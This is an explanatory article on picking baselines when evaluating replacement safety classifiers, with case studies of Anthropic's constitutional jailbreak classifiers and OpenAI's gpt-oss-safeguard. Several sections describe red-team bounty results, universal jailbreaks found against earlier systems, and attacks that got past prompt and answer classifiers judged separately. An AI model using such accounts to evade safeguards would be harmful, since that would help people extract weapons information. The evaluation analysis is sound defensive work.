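# Choosing comparison baselines when evaluating replacement AI models and safety classifiers

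## What a comparison baseline is and what it decides

A comparison baseline is the system or state of affairs with which an evaluator compares a new system. Developers need one whenever they want to replace something that already works, such as a language model or a safety classifier. A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, responses or posts as allowed or not allowed, and a content filter then acts on the labels. The claim that a replacement is better is meaningless unless it specifies what the replacement is better than. A classifier can be much better than every published one and still be worse than the one a company already uses, even if all the measurements are correct.

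The same code can show very different speedups depending on the baseline. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that tune the software on which language models run, one piece of code is 10.6 times as fast as the naive version the agent started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the agent actually improved on. *AutoTuneBench* reports the lower figure and treats the higher one as an artefact.

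### The baselines and their questions

The incumbent is the system now in use, and the candidate is the model or classifier that might replace it. A developer deciding whether to switch most needs to compare the two, because the difference between them is what will change for users when the switch happens.

A research baseline is a published or openly available system that researchers compare new systems against in papers and benchmarks. For safety classifiers, these are mostly open "guard models" of the kind *ExpGuard* (2026) describes, such as Meta's Llama Guard series, WildGuard and BeaverDam. In a typical comparison, *GLiGuard* (2026) tests a new classifier against open guard models 23 to 90 times its size and reports that its F1, a composite score, is within 1.7 points of the best of them at judging prompts. This is decent evidence of an advance in method, since the small model achieves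 nearly the same quality with far less computation. But a company that already runs a different classifier learns little from this comparison about whether to switch.

The undefended baseline is the same AI model with its safety classifiers switched off, and evaluators use it to find out whether the classifiers have any effect. The model may still refuse many harmful requests because of its training, so the comparison isolates what the classifiers add. Researchers run a similar test within a single model, called an ablation, by removing a component and checking whether performance drops. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts ablations among the comparisons that any new deep learning method needs, along with comparisons to simpler models and to the best existing ones.

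A human baseline is the performance of people on the same task. Developers use it to ask whether a system is safe enough or good enough, because the error rate of competent people is a standard that does not come from another machine. Building one takes a lot of work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) used two people per task, with a soft limit of four hours, and its baseline reflects people who could use an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. Most benchmark papers have no human baseline; *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with one and 305 without. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations,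 accepts substitutes such as expert judgement or the scores of previously released models. However, a comparison with earlier models tests whether the system differs from them rather than whether it is safe enough.

One baseline can fill more than one of these roles. If human moderators review every post today, they are both the human baseline and the incumbent. Llama Guard, a research baseline, is also the incumbent at a company that runs it unmodified.

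### Comparator and test data

The choice of comparator is separate from the choice of test data. A developer can compare a candidate with the incumbent or with a research baseline, and can run either comparison on a public benchmark, stored traffic or live users. The two choices are easy to confuse, and a mistake in either can undermine the comparison.

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) compares two new Polish safety classifiers with open guard models on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from Polish users' conversations with language models. One of the guard models, the larger Llama Guard 3, has an F1 of 0.939 on English responses. On the Polish prompts, only 13.6% of the texts it flagged were harmful, even by its own definition of harm. The figure for the smaller of the two new classifiers was 77.7%. The same comparator is therefore strong on the English data but raises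 too many false alarms to be useful to a Polish service.

Anyone choosing a filter for Polish users should go by the Polish figures, but with some caution. They come from one sample, with each model at its default settings and working to its own definition of harm. The annotators also labelled only texts that at least one classifier had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts all the classifiers missed. Platforms replacing a moderation system face a harder version of this problem, known as selective labels, because they have true labels only for the items the existing system flagged.

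### Error rates and the operating point

Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and the base rate is the share of harmful items in everything that comes in. Precision follows from the other three. With base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

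$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

When harmful items are rare, $b$ is tiny and $1-b$ is almost 1, so even a small $F$ can swamp the correct flags.

Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The operating point is that threshold and the recall and false positive rate that result from it. Lowering the threshold increases both recall and false alarms. Wróbel and colleagues recalibrated the threshold for crime-related content between two versions of their smaller classifier. The false positive rate on real user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, and recall on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. A reader who sees only the false positive rates will think the classifier got better, and one who sees only the recall figures will think it got worse.

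An operating point can also move when the classifier itself doesn't change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and whose thresholds stay fixed when the model is updated. In the paper's test, a classifier counts as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or at least halves after the update. When the rate falls, the filter may look better to users while letting more harmful material through.

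Summary scores tend to hide all this. Accuracy, the share of items a classifier labels correctly, reflects one threshold and the test set's particular mix of items. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is a fair measure of how well a classifier ranks items, but most of the area lies at false positive rates that no service would tolerate, and AUC does not depend on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violent crime, gives the precision at an AUC of 0.70 as about 70% when half of all cases are positive, about 25% when a tenth are, and about 10% when 3% are.

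In a more drastic case, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audited systems that look for unusual events in surveillance video, with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.9. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the unusual frames, and on the same kind of footage used for calibration, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, or nearly three-quarters of all frames at ten frames a second.

The classifier with the better summary score can even do worse at the operating point. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had a fine-tuned safety classifier either decide at once or write out its reasoning first. Reasoning raised average accuracy across nine test sets from 76.9% to 80.6%, but with a false positive rate of 15.3%, so they tightened the threshold until the classifier flagged at most 1% of harmless items. Recall was then 40.0% without reasoning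 and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushes scores towards the extremes, so wrong answers also get near-certain scores and a strict threshold can't separate them from the right ones.

For that classifier, the AUC at least ranked the two modes correctly (0.884 without reasoning, 0.855 with it). For another model, Qwen2.5-32B without any fine-tuning, the AUCs were practically tied at 0.882 with reasoning and 0.879 without, but recall at a 1% false positive rate was 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies the detection of hidden instructions that hijack a language model, reports recall at fixed false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because harmless prompts dominate real traffic, though even 1% is a lenient limit for a busy service.

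### A million messages

Suppose a service handles a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and its developer knows the error rates of the incumbent, a candidate and a research baseline. The numbers are invented. The benchmark in the table has equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy on the benchmark | Harmful messages caught in use | False alarms in use | Precision in use |
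|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80% | 0.05% | 90.0% | 800 | about 500 | 62% |
| Candidate | 90% | 0.5% | 94.8% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Research baseline | 70% | 2% | 84.0% | 700 | 19,980 | 3% |
| No classifier | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | – |

The candidate clearly wins on the benchmark, where accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless messages that the classifier lets through, or (90 + 99.5)/2 for the candidate. It also beats the research baseline in use, catching 200 more harmful messages and raising a quarter as many false alarms. A paper introducing the candidate could truthfully report all of this.

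For a developer considering a switch, the candidate would catch 100 more harmful messages than the incumbent and raise about 4,500 more false alarms, or 45 for each additional catch. That may be acceptable if the harmful messages are instructions for a weapon and a false alarm only makes the user rephrase a question. The false alarms are a serious problem if every flag suspends an account or goes to a human reviewer. Error rates can't settle whether the extra catches justify the false alarms, and the benchmark results did not show this trade-off.

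Accuracy on the real traffic is no better a guide. The incumbent scores 99.93%, the candidate 99.49%, and no classifier at all 99.90%, so by this measure using no classifier is better than using the candidate. Averaging the two classes equally, as the benchmark does, errs in the opposite direction. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that this balanced accuracy can overstate usefulness, because when nearly everyone is healthy, even a low false positive rate produces a prohibitive number of false alarms.

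The table has only one operating point for each system, so it doesn't show whether the candidate is the worse classifier. If the developer raised the candidate's threshold until it also flagged only 0.05% of harmless messages, its recall might be above or below 80%. To compare the classifiers themselves, the developer has to hold one of the two error rates equal and compare the other.

### Weak baselines in research

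Many reported research advances have shrunk or vanished once someone ran the comparison properly. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) reviewed studies of algorithms that predict a person's mood or stress from data such as smartphone records. About 77% of the studies used a population baseline, which guesses the same state for everybody. People differ a lot from one another but little from day to day, so an algorithm that has learned only who is usually cheerful easily beats that baseline. Guessing each person's own average explains over 80% of the variance in some measures of mood. The paper proposes reporting "user lift", the error of this personal guess minus the error of the algorithm, which is zero for an algorithm that has learned only each person's average.

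Picking the right baseline does not help if researchers run it badly. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) re-ran matrix factorization, an older technique, with careful settings on the MovieLens 10M film ratings. Recommendation researchers had reported five years of steady progress on this dataset. Earlier papers had listed the Bayesian version of matrix factorization with a prediction error of 0.8197. The re-run gave 0.7633, slightly below the 0.7634 of the best new method, and refinements known for almost a decade lowered the error to 0.7485.

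The usual safeguards had not caught this. The differences in the earlier papers were often statistically significant, but significance measures the variation within one setup and does not show whether the setup is any good. Reproducibility does not help either, since anyone who reruns badly tuned code gets the same bad result. Rendle and colleagues suspect that incentives are a cause, because researchers seldom get a publication for making an old method work better.

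The problem has persisted. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on machine learning for graphs (networks of linked items, such as molecules or citations). In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a result significantly worse than one already on record for the same method elsewhere. This figure is somewhat harsh, because a single bad result is enough to count a paper, Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the extraction may have merged results from different test protocols. Still, the gaps are not trivial. In 38.5% of cases, the better figure closed at least half the distance between the worse figure and the best known result on the dataset. The rates were lower for a benchmark suite whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, which fits the idea that researchers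 use stronger numbers when they can easily look them up.

Ellington and colleagues addressed the same problem by having an AI model, Claude Opus 5, build the missing baselines. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals and allowed each attempt half an hour of running time, without specialised chips or pretrained models. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the median attempt matched or beat the published deep learning method. They scored each baseline by how much of the gap between a trivial guess and the published result it closed, and the median over all tasks was 95.5%. A minor flaw is that the model could often read the published score in the task's documentation, though it could not see the test answers.

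Using more baselines seems to help a little. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) reviews 28 studies of methods for selecting the informative columns of a dataset. In the studies from the 1990s and 2000s, researchers compared a new method with an average of 2.6 baselines, and the new method won on every dataset. By the 2020s, the average was 7.7 baselines, and the new method won on 68.5% of datasets.

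### For and against each baseline

The system already in use is the most relevant baseline for deciding whether to replace it. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting standard for science that relies on machine learning, distinguishes scientific claims from predictive work inside companies. A company has often already decided to use some model and only needs to choose which one, so relative accuracy matters more than absolute accuracy. Its finding need not hold outside the company, whereas a scientific claim has to name the population it covers. By this reasoning, a developer with a working filter could ignore how a candidate replacement compares with Llama Guard.

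Using the incumbent as the baseline also carries over its weaknesses. If the incumbent misses most threats in Polish, a candidate with the same blind spot will match it and pass. A poor incumbent makes a mediocre candidate look good, and when each version only has to match the one before it, small losses can add up over the years. This is baseline drift, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. Outsiders can rarely check the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues point out that proprietary models can change without adequate notice, so even a researcher with access may find next month that the comparator no longer exists.

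An open research baseline avoids these faults. Anyone can download the same version and repeat the test, and its blind spots are not those of the company evaluating its own model. The drawback is that authors have a lot of freedom in setting up the comparison. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that they usually choose the competitors, re-score them themselves, and choose the benchmarks. It cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed to solve a class of equations faster with machine learning than with numerical methods. Sixty of those papers made the numerical methods look worse than they were.

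The undefended baseline, which has no classifier, is very easy to beat. In the million-message example, even the research baseline beats it, although 97 of every 100 flags are wrong. But comparing against no classifier reveals the full number of false alarms. The candidate produces 4,995, which is only about 4,500 more than the incumbent, because the incumbent already produces about 500 that the company has long since stopped noticing. Human baselines provide an outside standard, but the result depends heavily on which humans are used. In *AppSci-Bench*, the AI agent did worse than the stronger of the two participants on most tasks, but worse than both on only some, so a different pair could have changed the conclusion.

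A baseline can sometimes be as relevant as the incumbent and as open as a research baseline. In the Netflix Prize, which Rendle and colleagues cite as the counterexample to MovieLens, the baseline was Cinematch, the company's own recommender, with a published error of 0.9514. Netflix released data, kept the test ratings to itself, and promised the prize to the first team that cut the error by 10%. Because only the error counted, participants kept improving simple methods as well as new ones. Reaching the target took about three years, and the methods that did best also did best on MovieLens a decade later. A safety classifier would be harder to open up in this way, because the test data would be users' private messages and attackers could practise on a public scoring service.

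## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: one replacement, several baselines

In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four versions of the safety classifiers that guard its Claude language models. The newest version flags 0.05% of real traffic. That rate is 7.6 times lower, 1.5 times lower, or slightly higher, depending on which earlier version is the baseline.

The classifiers guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks in particular, which are single strategies that extract detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. The concern is that a universal jailbreak could help people without expertise make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They would need reliable help with every step,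 which a jailbreak that works on only one question doesn't provide.

The name comes from the "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what content is permitted and forbidden. A language model writes example conversations from the rules, and the developers train the classifiers on those examples. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new examples.

### How the January 2026 system works

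The 2025 design had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that got past both because neither judged the answer together with its prompt. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. The exchange classifier costs about 50% more to run than the pair.

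To bring the cost down, they built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens all traffic, and a larger one checks only what the small one escalates. Escalation does not interrupt the user, so the small classifier can afford many false alarms. If screening costs $c_1$ per exchange, checking costs $c_2$, and the small classifier escalates a fraction $f$ of traffic, the total cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

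The screening classifier uses about a third as much compute as the checking classifier and escalates about 10% of traffic to it, so $C \approx 0.43\,c_2$, of which screening accounts for 77%.

The January 2026 system does the screening with almost no extra compute. A language model computes thousands of internal values, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. The new screening classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of these values, smoothed over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the system uses roughly $0.055\,c_2$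 of compute, or an eighth of what the cascade uses.

### The headline under each baseline

The table gives the results for all four systems. "Last generation" is Anthropic's rebuild of the 2025 design, and compute is relative to it. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, here for a bounty. A serious vulnerability is an attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

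| System | Model it guarded | Relative compute (%) | Production refusal rate (%) | Serious vulnerabilities / red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 0.073 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150.0 | 0.038 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 |
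| January 2026 system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 |

Cunningham and colleagues report in their abstract a 40-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.05%. The 40-fold figure is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the last generation and about 8-fold relative to the cascade.

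Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate with another baseline, the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues published in 2025. The new rate is 7.6 times lower, which Anthropic's announcement calls an 87% drop. The drop from the last generation is only 32%, and both the exchange classifier and the cascade refused less often than the new system. So no single predecessor both used 40 times as much compute and refused 7.6 times as often.

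Part of the 40-fold reduction in compute also comes from a newer base model and a more efficient pipeline, rather than the new design. These upgrades cut the larger classifier's compute to a third. An exchange classifier with the same upgrades would use about 50 on the table's scale, making the reduction about 14-fold. This is a mild case of a problem Rendle and colleagues found in recommendation research, where new methods were compared with poorly tuned old ones.

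The relevant baseline for the decision to switch is the system already in use, which was probably the cascade if the systems were deployed in the order of the table. In that case, the switch cut compute to an eighth and added about 14 refusals per 100,000 requests. This looks like a good trade, though a reader of the headline figures would expect refusals to fall.

The candidate system, as well as the baseline, differs between versions of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. One version, on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR, describes the two-stage cascade as the "production-grade" system and reports a 5.4-fold saving and a 0.036% refusal rate. The abstract in the conference proceedings uses that term for the probe-based system, which has the larger saving and the higher refusal rate.

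### What the 0.38% measured

The classifiers behind the 0.38% figure blocked only chemical weapons content, whereas the 2026 systems cover all of CBRN. Sharma and colleagues also had improved classifiers for all of CBRN, with a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. The new rate is 35 times lower than that. Their first prototype, which red-teamers attacked for over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the least flattering of the three comparisons, but the 0.38% figure comes from classifiers with a narrower task.

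The two rates also measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in the refusal rate when classifiers were added, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 random conversations. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this increase as not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the new system flags, including any that the model would have refused anyway. One conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per conversation will tend to be higher than a rate per query.

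Most of the fall happened before the new design. The rate fell 5.2-fold, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.073% for the rebuilt last generation, which has the same basic architecture. The new design's rate is 0.050%, lower by a further factor of 1.5. The larger drop could have several explanations, including the rebuild's different models, its different constitution, or a stricter threshold.

### Matching the operating points

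Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The 2026 comparison of the previous generation with the exchange classifier used a target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. A stricter target can reduce refusals even if the classifier is no better.

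Matching operating points removes this ambiguity. An evaluator runs every system on the same harmless conversations and sets each threshold so that each system flags the same share of them. For system $A$ with score $s_A$ and a target of 0.1%, the threshold $t_A$ satisfies

$$P(s_A > t_A \mid \text{harmless}) = 0.001$$

The evaluator then runs all systems on the same attacks and compares their recall. The hypothetical candidate with 90% recall still needed this comparison. The comparison takes a lot of data because a 0.1% threshold flags only ten conversations in 10,000, and chance alone typically changes that count by about three.

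Comparing classifiers at a single matched point can still mislead if one of them happens to do well there. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of low-compute classifiers, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered recall at a single false positive rate too noisy. They instead measured the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, rather than a tenth as much, as on a linear scale. But even the lowest rate they included, 0.1%, is twice the flag rate that the January 2026 system had in production.

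Cunningham, Wei and colleagues matched the refusal rates of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, each measured as a whole system. For the cascade, they set only the larger classifier, measured on its own, to a 0.1% refusal rate. The cascade refuses a message only when both stages flag it, so its overall refusal rate can't exceed 0.1% and may be lower. They give no corresponding WildChat figure in their description of the January 2026 system.

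The last generation and the exchange classifier both refused 0.1% on WildChat, but in production the last generation refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. WildChat only approximates Anthropic's private traffic, and thresholds that give two classifiers equal refusal rates on one kind of conversation can give unequal rates on another. The case for the exchange classifier still holds, because it refused less in production and had fewer vulnerabilities per query.

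The gap may also exist because the production rates come from different traffic. According to an appendix caption, each rate is from the first week after that system's deployment, so the weeks differ, as do the guarded models and presumably their users. A difference as small as 0.036% against 0.050% could come from what people were asking. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to run the systems on the same stored conversations and compare their decisions on each one.

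### A month of shadow deployment

According to the main text, the 0.05% refusal rate came instead from a shadow deployment. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the new system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded its decisions without acting on them. This is a much better way to measure a refusal rate than sampling 5,000 conversations, which would contain only two or three refusals at that rate. It tests the classifier on the traffic it will actually face, and a bad threshold harms nobody. The deployment also measured the escalation rate on real traffic, 5.5%, which determines most of the system's compute use.

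What it can't provide is the correct label for each flag. In the symbols of the precision formula,

$$\text{flag rate} = bR + (1-b)F$$

If one query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information and the system caught them all, a fifth of its flags would be correct. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% flag rate as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The figure works as an upper limit on the false positive rate, which can hardly exceed the flag rate when harmful queries are so rare. But a classifier with poor recall would also have a low flag rate.

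Shadow deployment also doesn't show how users react to being blocked. In live use, someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question and trigger another flag. The conversation continues in shadow deployment, so later messages may trigger flags that a real refusal would have prevented. Attackers get no feedback from a classifier that never blocks anything, so they have no reason to adapt to it.

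### One vulnerability against thirteen

Recall against determined attackers has to be measured by red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues claim that the January 2026 system is the most robust of the four, with one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000, or 3.7 times as many per query. But these counts are small, and an exact conditional test shows how much of the difference could be due to chance.

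Suppose that the two systems are equally robust. Each of the 14 vulnerabilities then had the same chance of turning up in the new system's queries, equal to their share of the total, $p = 198/893 \approx 0.222$. The probability that the new system would have at most one is

$$P(X \le 1) = (1-p)^{14} + 14p(1-p)^{13} \approx 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149$$

A result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time even if the new system were no improvement. The estimated ratio of the new system's rate to the old one's is 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 1.8, so the new system could be far more robust than the old one or somewhat less robust.

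A single finding changes the probability a great deal. If the red-teamers had found no vulnerabilities in the new system, the total would have been 13 and the probability $(1-p)^{13} \approx 0.038$. If they had instead sent the new system 695,000 queries, as they did the old one, the probability would have been below 0.05 even with up to five vulnerabilities found in the new system.

Pooled, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, with a one-sided p of about 0.045 against the last generation. All three judge the whole exchange, so this is some evidence that doing so helps. The evidence is weak because nobody planned the pooling before seeing the results, and we can infer little from it about the January 2026 system in particular.

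The test also treats queries as independent, but one skilled person may send thousands of them and find several related weaknesses, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The systems also guarded different models, which confounds the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a minor problem because they think the classifiers provide most of the protection. Sharma and colleagues' results give some support for this. On a sample of red-team prompts, ordinary refusal training lowered the attack success rate from about 16% to 14%, and classifiers then lowered it to 0.5%.

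The changes to the bounty programme are harder to dismiss. Before testing the cascade and the January 2026 system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. It also gave participants practice questions with grading criteria and let them send queries without using up credits. The practice material and higher top reward probably raised the number of discoveries per query. Free queries and lower rewards for partial success probably lowered it, since participants could send more queries for each discovery and had less reason to submit attacks that weren't universal. It is unclear whether the changes raised or lowered the rate overall.

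The cascade and the January 2026 system had the same revised rules, so comparing them is fairer. Their counts are five in 569,000 and one in 198,000. The same test gives a probability of about 0.5, so the red-teaming detected no difference between them.

Discovery times don't settle the comparison either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fastest discovery against the new system took 30 hours, the longest minimum of the four systems. But it was the only discovery against that system, and the shortest of 13 times will nearly always be lower than a single time.

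Anthropic also reports that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the new system in an estimated 1,736 hours. This is encouraging, but earlier systems looked equally strong for a while. When Anthropic opened a version of the 2025 system to the public for a week, nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one with a universal jailbreak, after roughly 3,700 hours of collective effort. No one in the cascade's bounty programme met the strict standard of getting answers as detailed as an undefended model's to every question, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

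### The undefended model as a yardstick

All these counts depend on Anthropic's definition of a harmful answer, which is based on an undefended model's answers. Sharma and colleagues asked a "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, the forbidden questions. A language model turns its answers into a rubric listing their key information. Another model then checks how much of that information appears in an answer that a red-teamer extracted. The attack counts as successful on a question if the extracted answer scores at least half as high as the average helpful-only answer.

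This gives graders a consistent standard, so they don't have to judge danger from scratch. But some red-teamers learned to score points on the rubric with answers that Sharma and colleagues consider much less useful than the undefended model's. The standard also shifts if developers rebuild the rubric for each new model, because a more capable model gives more detailed answers, and half of that detail is a larger amount.

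Comparing with an undefended model also shows how much a jailbreak reduces the model's performance. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, without any attack, but 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore end up with a much less competent assistant.

The ordinary undefended baseline, unlike a helpful-only model, keeps its refusal training. Adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. On the sample of red-team prompts, the rate fell from 14% to 0.5%, as reported above. The undefended rates differ so much because of the test data. Sharma and colleagues had removed synthetic prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model, which raises the undefended success rate. The red-teamers had written their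 prompts to get past classifiers, often changing the question so much that an undefended model no longer gave the harmful answer.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards approximate the worst case, in which someone defeats the safeguards or steals the model. Results with safeguards help show whether the company can offer the model through a controlled service. They give only a lower limit on the possible harm, because nobody can try every attack.

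Either kind of result can mislead on its own. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe, but it may not be once someone breaks its safeguards. A model that complies may be harmless if it lacks dangerous knowledge, in which case its weak safeguards are mainly a concern for later models. If a model has dangerous knowledge and refuses reliably, offering it through a controlled service may be acceptable, but publishing its weights would not be.

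Publishing detailed results could help attackers. Bowen and colleagues accept that this justifies some secrecy and propose that companies give the full results to government bodies. Developers would also have to do extra work to build an undefended version, since they often train for helpfulness and refusal together.

The two Constitutional Classifiers papers show how much the classifiers reduce what an attacker can get, as a fraction of what an undefended model would give. They do not establish how dangerous the undefended model's answers would be in the real world, which matters because a vulnerability is far more serious in a model that could really help someone build a weapon.

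### What Anthropic has reported since

In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a later model, Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change, meant to reduce false positives, cut blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This is close to January's 87%, but the baseline here is the safeguard previously in use on the same model, so the figure is more informative about what changed for users. It doesn't show how much harmful material the looser safeguard lets through, or how much of the cut came from better classification rather than from permitting more topics.

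Anthropic has also compared Fable 5 with its older models. In September 2026, it said it had banned scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that recent models such as Fable 5 have stronger safeguards than earlier ones, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is compatible with the August change, because a safeguard can be looser than it was in July and still be stricter than those on older models.

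In a more serious disclosure, Anthropic reported that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, and many of the vendors who vetted them lacked adequate screening. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. The gap covers the whole month of the shadow deployment. Flag rates and red-teaming results apply only to traffic that passes through the classifier, and for these exchanges Anthropic was running the undefended baseline.

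## OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier: ahead of public baselines, behind the in-house one

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers that anyone can download and run. In OpenAI's internal accuracy test, both beat every general-purpose model but lost to Safety Reasoner, an in-house classifier that OpenAI has not released. If the comparison had left out Safety Reasoner, the new release would have ranked first.

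### A classifier that reads the policy

Most safety classifiers learn from thousands of texts that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier is never given the policy itself, so the developer has to retrain it if the policy changes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as input with each piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A gaming forum could write its own policy on posts about cheating and edit it whenever the flags looked wrong.

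The two sizes, 120b and 20b, are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open general-purpose models. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. At the time of the release, Safety Reasoner checked the outputs of OpenAI's image generator and its video model Sora 2 as they were generated, and it helped safeguard GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all compute.

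For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they pass on, much like Anthropic's two-stage cascade. OpenAI's incumbent in these areas is therefore the whole pipeline. Even a perfect score for Safety Reasoner would not show how much harmful content the first stage misses.

### Every label has to be right

OpenAI's internal test gives a model several policies at once, and the model has to decide whether each text violates each policy. A text counts as correct only if every one of these labels is right. For $n$ texts and $k$ policies, with true labels $y_{ij}$ and predicted labels $\hat{y}_{ij}$,

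$$\text{multi-policy accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{ij}=y_{ij}]$$

A model that gets nine of a text's ten labels right scores zero for that text. The table shows the results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), along with F1 scores on two public datasets.

| System | Multi-policy accuracy (%) | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (%) | F1 on ToxicChat (%) |
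|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (in-house) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
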